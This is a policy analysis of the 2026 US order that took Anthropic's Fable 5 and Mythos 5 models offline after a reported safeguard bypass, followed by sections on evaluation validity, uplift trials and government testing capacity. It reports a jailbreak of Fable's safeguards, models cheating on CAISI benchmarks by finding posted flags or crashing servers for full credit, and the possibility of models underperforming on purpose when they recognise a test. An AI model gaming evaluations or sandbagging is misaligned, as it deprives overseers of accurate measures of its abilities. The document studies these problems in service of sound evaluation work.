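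According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos also said that with the bypass, Fable could produce a proof of concept for a flaw, but only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. He added that a user could not give Fable a whole operating-system kernel and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon was not claiming otherwise. If he was right, the officials who told Fox Business that the bypass had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos were mistaken.

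The letter is stronger evidence about AI models in general than about this bypass. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read the report, and many of them used such models in their work, so they had a stake in the outcome. The signatories also wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at this than any other model, which supports the government's case on that point.

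The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of the facts. The NSA may have seen something worse than what is public, but no one outside the government can give much weight to a finding that has been described publicly only as "proof".

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Trump met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at the G7 summit in France the next day. When Axios (2026) asked Trump whether he saw Anthropic or Amodei as a threat to national security, he answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe."

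On 26 June, Lutnick allowed an approved list of more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left Fable restricted. Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes his public statement that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

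Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during everyday programming. The company promised the government more early access to its models and safeguards, and began work with Amazon and others on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only source for that verdict, and it had a strong incentive to quote the most flattering part. If the report is accurate, the government's own specialists thought highly of the protections that other officials had treated as broken.

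### Scoring the procedure

**Notice** was poor. Anthropic knew that the government was unhappy, because officials had threatened it with export controls a couple of weeks earlier over the telecommunications firm. But no published rule defined what kind of bypass would get a product taken offline, and officials had let the release go ahead. The first call on 12 June came less than five hours before the order. The Commerce Department used what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a letter takes effect at once and avoids the public consultation that a new rule would normally require.

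The **reasons** were thin and kept changing. Lutnick's letter said that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Other people gave reporters other reasons. One told Semafor that the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks.

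Each of those reasons calls for a different response. Anthropic could patch a jailbreak or cut off a suspicious user, but it could do little about the state of the government's computers. The company says officials never mentioned Chinese access to Mythos when discussing the jailbreak with it.

The government failed on **disclosure of evidence** on the day of the order but did better afterwards. On 12 June Anthropic had to guess which report was behind the order. Over the next two weeks it went through the report and the evidence with officials and Amazon. Congress also lacked the evidence at first. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick the 12 questions in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of the bodies that took part in them.

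Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. He testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who did the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* had reported that officials told CAISI to stop similar work while they implemented the June executive order. Kessler could still be right, since CAISI might have had earlier results or made an exception. A dated assessment, even a heavily redacted one, would settle whether CAISI did the analysis.

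The **chance to reply** was the best part of the procedure. Amodei had three calls with cabinet members in one afternoon, which few companies get, and he made his main argument before the order arrived. But he was responding to evidence that his company had not received in writing, and the people on the calls had already asked him to pull the model.

The order did badly on **proportion**, most clearly in its treatment of Mythos 5. Amazon had reported a way round Fable's safeguards. Mythos was already available with fewer safeguards to organisations that Anthropic had vetted, so Amazon's finding did not make it more dangerous. Worries about which partners had access might have justified restricting Mythos, but the obvious remedy was to shorten the list of partners, which is roughly what Lutnick did two weeks later. The order also covered citizens of allied countries, although the danger Lutnick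 named came from a handful of adversaries. Rozenshtein noted that a control on foreign staff might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

**Consistency** is harder to judge. An administration official told Axios that other models were not threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. That distinction is sensible because a bypass matters more when the model is stronger. Officials also limited OpenAI's next release that month, so Anthropic was not their only target. But the government had not published any such bar, and unrestricted models also had the abilities described in Amazon's report. Anthropic was also in a court fight with the Pentagon at the time, which gave outsiders a reason to suspect a grudge. A source familiar with the administration's thinking added to that suspicion by telling Axios that the solution might be an attitude fix, after which "everyone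 feels safe, secure and happy". Competitors can't use that remark to work out what their own models must do to pass.

The order received no independent review. The Commerce Department issued it, negotiated over it and decided when to lift it. Kessler testified that such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Legion LegalTech, an American customer that had lost access, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike the order down. The company dropped the suit after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), and no judge in that case decided whether the order was lawful.

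Anthropic complied within five hours anyway, under threat of criminal penalties. Kessler seemed content with this kind of acceptance. He told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path laid out in the president's order. But the threat of penalties does not give a company any reason to think the next finding is correct, and it encourages the company to tell the government less.

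The company might well have accepted a fairer process. In its statement that night, it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had made much the same argument in an essay several days before the letter came, so this position was not just a reaction to the order.

### When there is no time for a hearing

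Officials who believe a cyberweapon is loose can't be expected to hold a hearing before ordering a model offline. A jailbreak can spread across the internet in hours. If someone uses it to break into a bank or a power grid, no later ruling will undo the damage, whereas Anthropic can switch a model back on. Attackers could also learn from advance notice that there is a jailbreak to find and little time to use it. Restaurant inspectors likewise close a kitchen before holding a hearing if diners are already in hospital.

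This is a good argument for acting before the company has had its full say, but a much weaker one for dropping the other elements of fair procedure. Only Anthropic could repair Fable's safeguards, so giving it the evidence in writing would have sped up the repair. The government would have needed only a minute to write a sentence explaining which danger worried it. An emergency also can't explain why the order runs "until further notice", with no date by which anyone has to justify it.

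Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a way to combine speed with fairness. When a credible and acute threat appears, a review body would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then impose a temporary restriction. Independent experts would validate the finding, and the body would have to publish or file a written decision within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof, the order would lapse if officials missed a deadline, and a court could review the result. Remedies would be graduated, so a narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and closer monitoring, and a complete shutdown would no longer be the standard response.

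Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough for a review, even though developers spend months probing their own models, because the reviewers would only check one specific claim against results they already held from testing before release. The June dispute suits this kind of review well, because much of it was about whether other public models could do what Fable had done. Anthropic says it had an answer to that question on the first evening.

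The plan's 30-day limit is longer than the 18-day shutdown, so a written decision might have come after Fable was already back. Most of the benefit would have to come from the 72-hour check and the milder remedies. If reviewers had confirmed by Monday 15 June that the flaw was narrow, Anthropic could have kept Fable running while it trained the new classifier, and Mythos 5 would never have had to go offline.

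Temporary orders could also become a habit. They are easy for an official to issue, and a company that wins its challenge on the third day has still lost three days of business and perhaps some customers permanently. Automatic expiry and requiring a named official to sign the finding both help. Who checks the finding also matters. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 people, and its leaders can be dismissed at will by the Commerce Secretary, who in June would have been asking them to review his own work.

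Hacking risks are also easier to check quickly than other dangers. Reviewers can run the same software task on several models in an afternoon. If a bypass gave people advice on growing a pathogen, finding out whether the advice would help a novice could take weeks of laboratory work. Officials would then have to decide with incomplete evidence whether to restrict the model. The fairest course would probably be to restrict only the biological material, and to let the restriction expire every few weeks unless officials give new reasons for keeping it.

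## Validity: what a test score shows about national-security risk

Officials rarely care about a model's score for its own sake. They want to know whether releasing the model would make a serious attack more likely, and whether the extra danger justifies holding it back. To get there from a score, they have to accept a chain of claims such as these:

1. The model solved 70 percent of a set of hacking tasks.
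2. At its best, with good tools and plenty of computing power, it could do about that well on similar work outside the test.
3. Attackers could not do nearly as well with the tools they already have.
4. Some people would use the extra help, and their attacks would do serious damage.
5. The added danger is above the level at which the government should act.

The test directly supports only the score, and every later claim needs its own evidence. The dispute over Fable 5, for example, was mostly about uplift, because Anthropic denied that the flaws its model had found gave attackers anything new.

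### What a model can do at its best

UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 used two kinds of task. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that the model has to take over step by step. The Last Ones, a 32-step range, imitates a company's network.

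Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level challenges, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. It completed the whole attack in The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called this a step up from earlier frontier models.

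Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often the model would succeed. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the true success rates that fit the data, runs from 7 to 65 percent. In later tests, UK AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, which could easily be a lucky run. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. Even one honest success there would have shown that the model could do it, though ten attempts are too few to show how reliably.

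Small gaps between models are also hard to interpret. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of UK AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6 percent. The expert tasks are one of four difficulty levels in a suite of 95 tasks, so a slightly different choice of expert tasks might have reversed the order. Estimating how a model would do on all tasks of the same kind requires a wider margin of error than reporting how it did on these particular tasks. NIST argues in its guidance document AI 800-3 that results are more statistically sound when evaluators analyse them with an explicit statistical model. Executive Gov reported that many evaluators still use simpler methods.

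A low score may mean only that the testers did not draw out the model's full ability. This process, called elicitation, can fail because of a vague instruction, a missing tool, too few attempts or too little computing power. Mythos Preview did better on UK AISI's tests when it had more computing power. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Length here means the time the tasks take human experts. The estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, but a well-funded attacker could pay for more.

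Testers should therefore treat a score as a minimum for what the model can do. That minimum can go out of date quickly, even when the model's name stays the same, as happened with a newer version of Mythos Preview. UK AISI's researchers said the latest models were beginning to exceed the limits of its cyber tests. Once several models solve nearly every task in a test, testers can no longer use it to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

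A model could also do badly on purpose, for example if it recognised the test and its training had taught it that high scores lead to restrictions. Its score would look the same as that of a model that lacked the ability. Testers can look for suspicious patterns, such as failing easy tasks but solving harder ones of the same type, or they can train the model briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps. Neither check is conclusive. In a safeguard test, a model that recognises a tester might refuse more often than it would with an ordinary user.

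### When a high score is wrong

Scores can also be too high. If test questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model may have memorized the answers. A model with internet access can look them up during the test, even if the questions are newer than its training data.

CAISI found cheating in its own test records. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by CAISI researchers Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it. CAISI had too many test transcripts for people to read, so it used AI models to search them for suspicious behaviour, and staff then checked the successful cases by hand.

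On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past hacking competitions, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 sometimes found flags or walkthroughs that people had posted online. About 0.3 percent of the test runs succeeded this way. Cheating was more common on CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, which asks a model to exploit a known software flaw. Models succeeded by cheating in 4.8 percent of those runs. In some tasks, for example, the model had to use the flaw to make a server stop responding. Several models instead flooded the server with data until it crashed, and the automatic scorer gave them full credit.

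These figures are minimums, because the search may have missed some cases. They are low enough that cheating probably did not change the overall picture of these models' abilities. But CAISI found that several models had exploited the same few loopholes, and its analysis of CVE-Bench covered only 15 tasks. On a test that short, one faulty task can shift a score by almost seven percentage points, which could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. Every model examined tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none guessed correctly.

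These problems are fairly easy to fix. Hamin and Edelman recommend reading the transcripts, closing the loopholes and agreeing on which tools a model may use. Evaluators can also keep some tasks private, as CAISI did with part of CVE-Bench, although this makes the test harder for outsiders to check. Evaluators will have to keep updating these fixes, because models that are better at solving problems are also likely to be better at finding loopholes. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide to such tests, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

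### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

The best way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance, and then compare how many in each group succeed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Of these participants, 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Nobody gave the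 participants a protocol or taught them to use the equipment. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five people without it (6.6 percent) did so. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also got further through most of the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

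The trial was too small to show that AI does not help novices make viruses. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish, but hardly anyone did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. That analysis is useful but weaker evidence, because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people finished.

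The result could understate or overstate the danger. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, so more skilled users might have got more help. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They warn against treating the result as a worst case. The trial is good evidence that high scores on biology benchmarks did not turn into large gains for novices in mid-2025, but it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026, because developers have released much stronger models since the trial.

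Other researchers have run trials on computers instead of in laboratories. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions over two months, and 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience attempted longer computing tasks. Such studies are cheaper than laboratory trials and avoid some of their hazards. But someone who can choose the right answer to a question about growing cells may still be unable to keep cells alive in a laboratory.

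### How many people a trial needs

A hypothetical trial illustrates why sample size matters. Researchers give a laboratory task to two groups of 50 novices, and only one group can use the model. Ten novices (20 percent) succeed without the model and 17 (34 percent) succeed with it, so the measured uplift is 14 percentage points.

Luck could have produced some of that gap. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from one trial to the next, is:

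√(0.20 × 0.80 / 50 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 50) ≈ 0.088, or 8.8 points

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 17 points, in each direction, so it runs from about −3 to 31 points. The trial is therefore consistent with the model slightly lowering the success rate, having no effect, or raising it by as much as 31 points. A company could cite the bottom of the interval and a worried official the top, and both would be describing the same trial correctly.

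Before starting, the researchers could have worked out how many people they needed. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size. If the true rates are 20 and 34 percent, the number of people needed in each group for 80 percent power is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.34 × 0.66) / 0.14² ≈ 154

With 50 in each group, a trial would have only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a real 14-point uplift. With 154 in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 4 and 24 points. Officials would then have good evidence of some uplift, but they still couldn't tell whether it was small or large.

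A bigger trial takes more time and money, and governments may have little time. The laboratory work in Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks, and the results came out about six months later. Even if Executive Order 14409 covered biology, a trial like this would not fit into its 30 days of early access. Officials would have to combine an older trial's results with a newer model's benchmark scores and estimate how much the difference mattered.

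### NIST's draft on measuring uplift

On 24 November 2026, NIST published the first public draft of its guidance on measuring uplift, SP 2400-801, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The draft treats uplift separately from the automated benchmarks covered in the earlier guide. NIST may still change the text in response to developers and other agencies. The Commerce Department had taken Fable 5 offline more than five months before NIST, its own standards agency, published a draft method for measuring uplift.

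An agreed method would have to settle several choices that can change the result, the most important being the comparison group. Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries in search engines to test whether AI helps at all. An official deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how much it adds to the models people can already use. A model might give a large uplift over a search engine and almost none over a competing model released a month earlier. Testers who only compare each new model with existing ones could also miss a slow build-up, since ten releases that each add a little may together add a lot. It would make sense to report both comparisons.

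Researchers must also choose whom to test, because a model's usefulness can depend on the user's skill. A model might save a trained biologist months but be unable to help a novice, or it might guide a beginner through a simple attack but be of little use to an expert. Researchers also have to decide how long participants get and whether partial progress counts. Two agencies that made these choices differently could both run careful trials of the same model and publish results that seem to conflict.

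### What failed jailbreaks prove

The public gets a model with its safeguards on, so the danger from the released product also depends on how well they hold.

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to find a universal jailbreak and every one fails. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, they could be 95 percent confident that the chance was below about 3 in 1,000. But an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts at those odds would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success:

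1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Lowering the odds that each attempt succeeds does not help much against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, testers making 1,000 attempts would see no successes about 61 percent of the time, while a group making 10,000 attempts would have a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Even those calculations overstate how well the safeguards work, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. They learn from each refusal, automate the search, and try ideas that the testers never thought of. They can also share what works, so thousands of others may be able to use a method that one person finds. A count of failed attempts therefore can't be used to set a firm limit on what a determined attacker could do.

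Testers' failures to find a jailbreak show roughly how much effort the safeguards can withstand. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, which is decent evidence that a casual user would not stumble on one. The narrower bypass that Amazon found did not contradict that. A useful report on safeguards would give the testers' hours, skills, methods and access to the system, since "no universal jailbreak found" could describe an afternoon's work by two people or several months' work by a large team.

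### From uplift to real attacks

Even a perfect uplift trial would not show how many attacks to expect, because that depends on how many people want to carry one out, what is stopping them, and whether the model helps with that obstacle. For example, a group that can't obtain a dangerous virus gains little from better advice on growing cells.

Small gains on each step can also multiply. Suppose a weapon takes five independent steps and a novice has a 20 percent chance of completing each one. He would finish about 3 times in 10,000. If a model raised each chance to 34 percent, he would finish about 45 times in 10,000, or 14 times as often. Real steps are less independent, because a person careful enough to keep cells alive will probably be careful with the next task too. In the pooled analysis of Hong and colleagues' trial, the estimated gain on the whole central sequence was about 1.3 times,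 no higher than for a typical single task, but the trial was too imprecise to rule out some multiplication.

Hackers can often fail and quickly try again, whereas a failed attempt to grow a virus may waste weeks. A hacker who gets into three networks out of ten can try thousands. But UK AISI's ranges are easier than many real targets. The model starts with access to the network, and UK AISI notes that the ranges have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. Completing The Last Ones therefore shows that a model can take over a small, undefended company network once it is inside, but not that it could take over a bank's network while a security team is watching. Defenders can also use the model to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them, so the overall harm to security could be smaller than the attacker's gain, or security could even improve.

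In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) compare most AI testing to a clinical trial, which shows what a drug does under controlled conditions. They argue that decision makers also need something like epidemiology, which tracks what happens when people use the drug in everyday life. They are writing about organisations that adopt AI, but the same gap exists in security. Records of attempted misuse and of attacks in which criminals used AI would help fill it. There may soon be plenty of such records for ordinary hacking, but officials can't wait for data from a biological attack that kills thousands of people.

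### Who decides how much danger is too much

People who agree that a model would raise the yearly chance of a major attack from 1.0 to 1.2 percent could still disagree about whether to release it, because they may value its benefits differently or accept different levels of risk.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, distinguish risk tolerance from risk thresholds, which people often confuse. Risk tolerance is how much risk a society will accept, and a risk threshold is the level above which someone must act. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. He did propose a limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, but he based it on risks the public already accepted in everyday life. In the United States,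 elected representatives and regulators helped set such limits.

AI has no comparable figure. Officials have not said publicly how much harm the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409 corresponds to. Khlaaf and West mainly criticise AI companies and AI safety organisations for choosing society's risk tolerance themselves. Their objection applies equally to an intelligence agency that chooses it in private.

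### Restricting a model on uncertain evidence

A sceptic could conclude that tests like these should never justify a restriction. The score is uncertain, the uplift is even more uncertain, and the estimate of real attacks is largely guesswork. The harms of a restriction are certain and immediate, because a company loses sales and defenders lose a tool. If officials can act on evidence this weak, they can restrict almost any model they dislike and cite a test afterwards.

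However, releasing a model is also a decision, and officials have to make it with the same poor evidence. Suppose a month's delay would cost $200 million and an attack would cost $50 billion. The delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 0.4 percentage points, but nobody can measure a change that small in advance. Officials who require proof before delaying a release are in effect assuming that the delay wouldn't lower the chance at all, and the evidence doesn't support that assumption either.

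This reply is correct, but it could also justify holding back every model without testing any of them, if an official assumes a large enough disaster. If the assumed attack would cost $5 trillion, for example, the same delay pays for itself by lowering the chance of an attack by just 1 in 25,000. A test contributes to the decision only if a different result would change it. Officials can show that it would by writing down, before they see the score, which results would clear the model and which would lead to a restriction.

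The severity of a restriction should also depend on the evidence. In the invented trial with 50 people in each group, the interval of −3 to 31 points would be a fair reason to block detailed help with that laboratory task for a few months while researchers ran a larger trial, but not to withdraw the whole model indefinitely. Stronger evidence could justify a more severe restriction. If a model repeatedly took over well-defended networks that no public model could take over, and its safeguards failed within hours, delaying its release would be reasonable even without an estimate of how many criminals would use it.

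Officials can also wait more safely for evidence about some models than about others. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers if it causes problems in its first months, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The case for acting on weak evidence is therefore strongest just before a model's weights become public.

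## Expertise: what AI companies know and what agencies know

To judge whether a model is dangerous, testers need to know how to get its best performance, how attacks and weapons work in practice, and how to design a sound measurement. AI companies know the most about their own models. Security agencies and weapons laboratories hold secrets about weapons that few company engineers are allowed to see, and institutes such as NIST specialise in measurement. A government tester has to combine all three kinds of expertise.

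Getting a model to perform at its best is mostly trial and error. Testers give it tools and instructions, watch where it gets stuck, change the setup and run it again. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, notes that testers also have to read through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to learn whether it solved a task by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. The developer's engineers have an advantage because they trained the model and have usually watched it work for months. They also have a commercial reason to keep what they learned to themselves. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, describes expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government "playing catch-up".

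The government knows more than AI companies about weapons, and its lead is greatest on nuclear weapons. If a model produces a design for part of a bomb, only someone who knows classified facts can tell whether the design would work or only looks plausible, and most engineers at AI companies lack the clearance to learn those facts. Even the test questions may be secret, because a good list would show a weapons designer which problems matter. Horizon's career guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* identifies Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia as three laboratories with both classified facilities and deep knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

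The government's lead is smaller in other fields. The NSA has some of the government's best hackers, but many other good ones work for private firms, and Amazon's researchers reported the way round Fable 5's safeguards. In biology, much of the relevant knowledge is published. Intelligence agencies may know more about which groups want to misuse it, but a university virologist may be better at spotting a mistake in a laboratory protocol.

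Measurement is the easiest of these skills to find outside AI companies and secret agencies, since universities train many statisticians. CAISI's Applied Systems team works on it full time. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, the team checks whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, whether their scores predict anything, and whether the statistics are sound. But a measurement institute can still build a faulty test, as CAISI did when its version of CVE-Bench gave models full credit for crashing a server the wrong way.

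A test can fail if the testers can't draw out a model's best answers, judge whether those answers are right, or measure performance reliably. Company engineers might get a model's best answer to a nuclear question without knowing whether it was right. A weapons scientist could judge the answer expertly but ask the question so badly that the model did poorly. Even working together, they might report a percentage score based on only six questions, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

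### How far behind the government is

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would put UK AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. IFP puts CAISI's funding at $15 million for the 2026 financial year because it counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain does.

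Most of the money goes on staff. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and a full cost of about $350,000 per employee. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and no computing, which is close to Rasser's estimate of roughly 30. IFP thinks CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than the ordinary scale allows. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

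CAISSI also limits its pool of candidates by employing only US citizens and expecting them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. At the end of September 2026, its careers page listed six teams, none of them hiring.

ABC News reported that the unit had also been losing people and had no permanent head, with NIST's director filling in. In October the White House was planning to take over three of the unit's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In an office of about 30, three senior people may be most of the people who know how to run a particular kind of test. Losing three people would matter less to a large company's safety team.

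The gap in computing power looks even wider, but it matters less than it appears to. In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, published *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a plan for a much larger testing centre. It cites an estimate that a secure cluster for evaluating frontier models would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips. Meta had used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models, and xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000. Testers can manage with far fewer because running a finished model takes much less computing than training one. They still can't use too little, because Claude Mythos Preview did better on UK AISI's hacking tests when it had more computing power.

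Security is harder to provide than chips. Some evaluations require the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and anyone who steals the weights can run the model. FAS therefore wants a facility that has no outside network connection and could withstand attacks by a hostile state. It cites researchers at the consulting firm Gladstone AI who believe no existing data centre or AI laboratory is secure enough. Without such a facility, the testing centre would have to leave the most valuable models on their developers' machines.

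### What national-security practitioners think

Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed national-security practitioners about AI. Of the 350 people it invited, 111 completed the survey. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87 percent of respondents had worked for the US government, including former under secretaries, retired generals and officials from the national laboratories.

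Many respondents wrote about a lack of technical expertise when asked about the biggest gap in their community's understanding of AI. Some complained that the government could not verify how a system would behave before using it for critical military work, so it had to trust companies' claims. One described policymakers as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Several feared that this dependence would lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A company that explains the technology to officials can also suggest rules that suit it.

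These findings are weaker evidence than the survey's headline numbers. They come from optional written answers, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not give the share of respondents who raised each worry. The question also asked respondents to name a gap, so those who were satisfied had little to write. The institute recruited respondents through its own networks and their suggestions. It partnered on the project with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a halt to work on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

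The respondents' claim that the government has no independent way to test AI is also too strong. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and FAS thought their rigour had earned it credibility with industry and government. Respondents may not have known about this work, since CAISI published little of it. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, where only 9 percent of the respondents with government experience had served, compared with 47 percent in the defence department. Or they may have known about the work but thought CAISI's staff of a few dozen was too small to count as an independent testing capability.

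The survey is useful evidence about acceptance because many of the respondents have worked in the agencies that would have to act on a test result, and some of them already doubt that the government can check what companies tell it. But they did not want to shut the companies out, and 38 percent chose coordination between government and the private sector from a list of gaps in defences against AI threats. They also disagreed on how to regulate the companies. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 36 percent favoured a mix of general and sector-specific rules, 31 percent sector-specific rules alone, and about a quarter federal rules covering every sector.

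### Can the government borrow experts without being captured?

A pessimist could conclude that government testing can't be both competent and trusted. To test a frontier model well, the government needs people who know how to get the best out of it, and it has to borrow them from AI companies. They arrive with their employers' ideas about what counts as dangerous, and many expect to go back. Their findings will therefore either favour the companies or appear to, and nobody who suspects capture will accept them.

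The government needs some of what the companies know, but it doesn't always need their staff. CAISI tested DeepSeek's open-weight model without asking DeepSeek for anything. For a closed model, the developer can give the government's testers its best tools and instructions along with the model.

Help of this kind is also fairly easy to check. If a company engineer shows testers a setup that doubles the model's score, and the testers find no cheating in the transcripts, the model can do the tasks, whatever the engineer's motives. The engineer can mislead them only by holding something back. To guard against that, testers can try their own setups or hire people who have worked on similar models elsewhere. A rival company's engineers would try hardest to make the model look dangerous, but no developer wants to give them access to an unreleased model.

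The government has several ways to find people who are not on a company's payroll:

- **The national laboratories.** They employ thousands of scientists and were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, according to Horizon. In mid-2025, Kratsios suggested the Energy Department as one possible home for tests on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The laboratories are a good source of weapons knowledge and secure computing, but a physicist who understands warheads still has to learn how to get a reluctant model to do its best.
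- **Fast hiring.** Tech Force, a federal programme that began in 2025, places technologists in agencies for limited periods. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 also ordered an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a pool of vetted outside experts whom agencies could call on when needed. Both could bring in people with recent experience, but many would come from the companies and return to them.
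- **Universities and non-profits.** NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers guest-researcher posts and collaborations with non-profit organisations. IFP adds that CAISI could borrow staff from other agencies or through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which covers universities and some non-profits but not ordinary companies. It considers these stopgaps too small to sustain even a minimal version of the centre.

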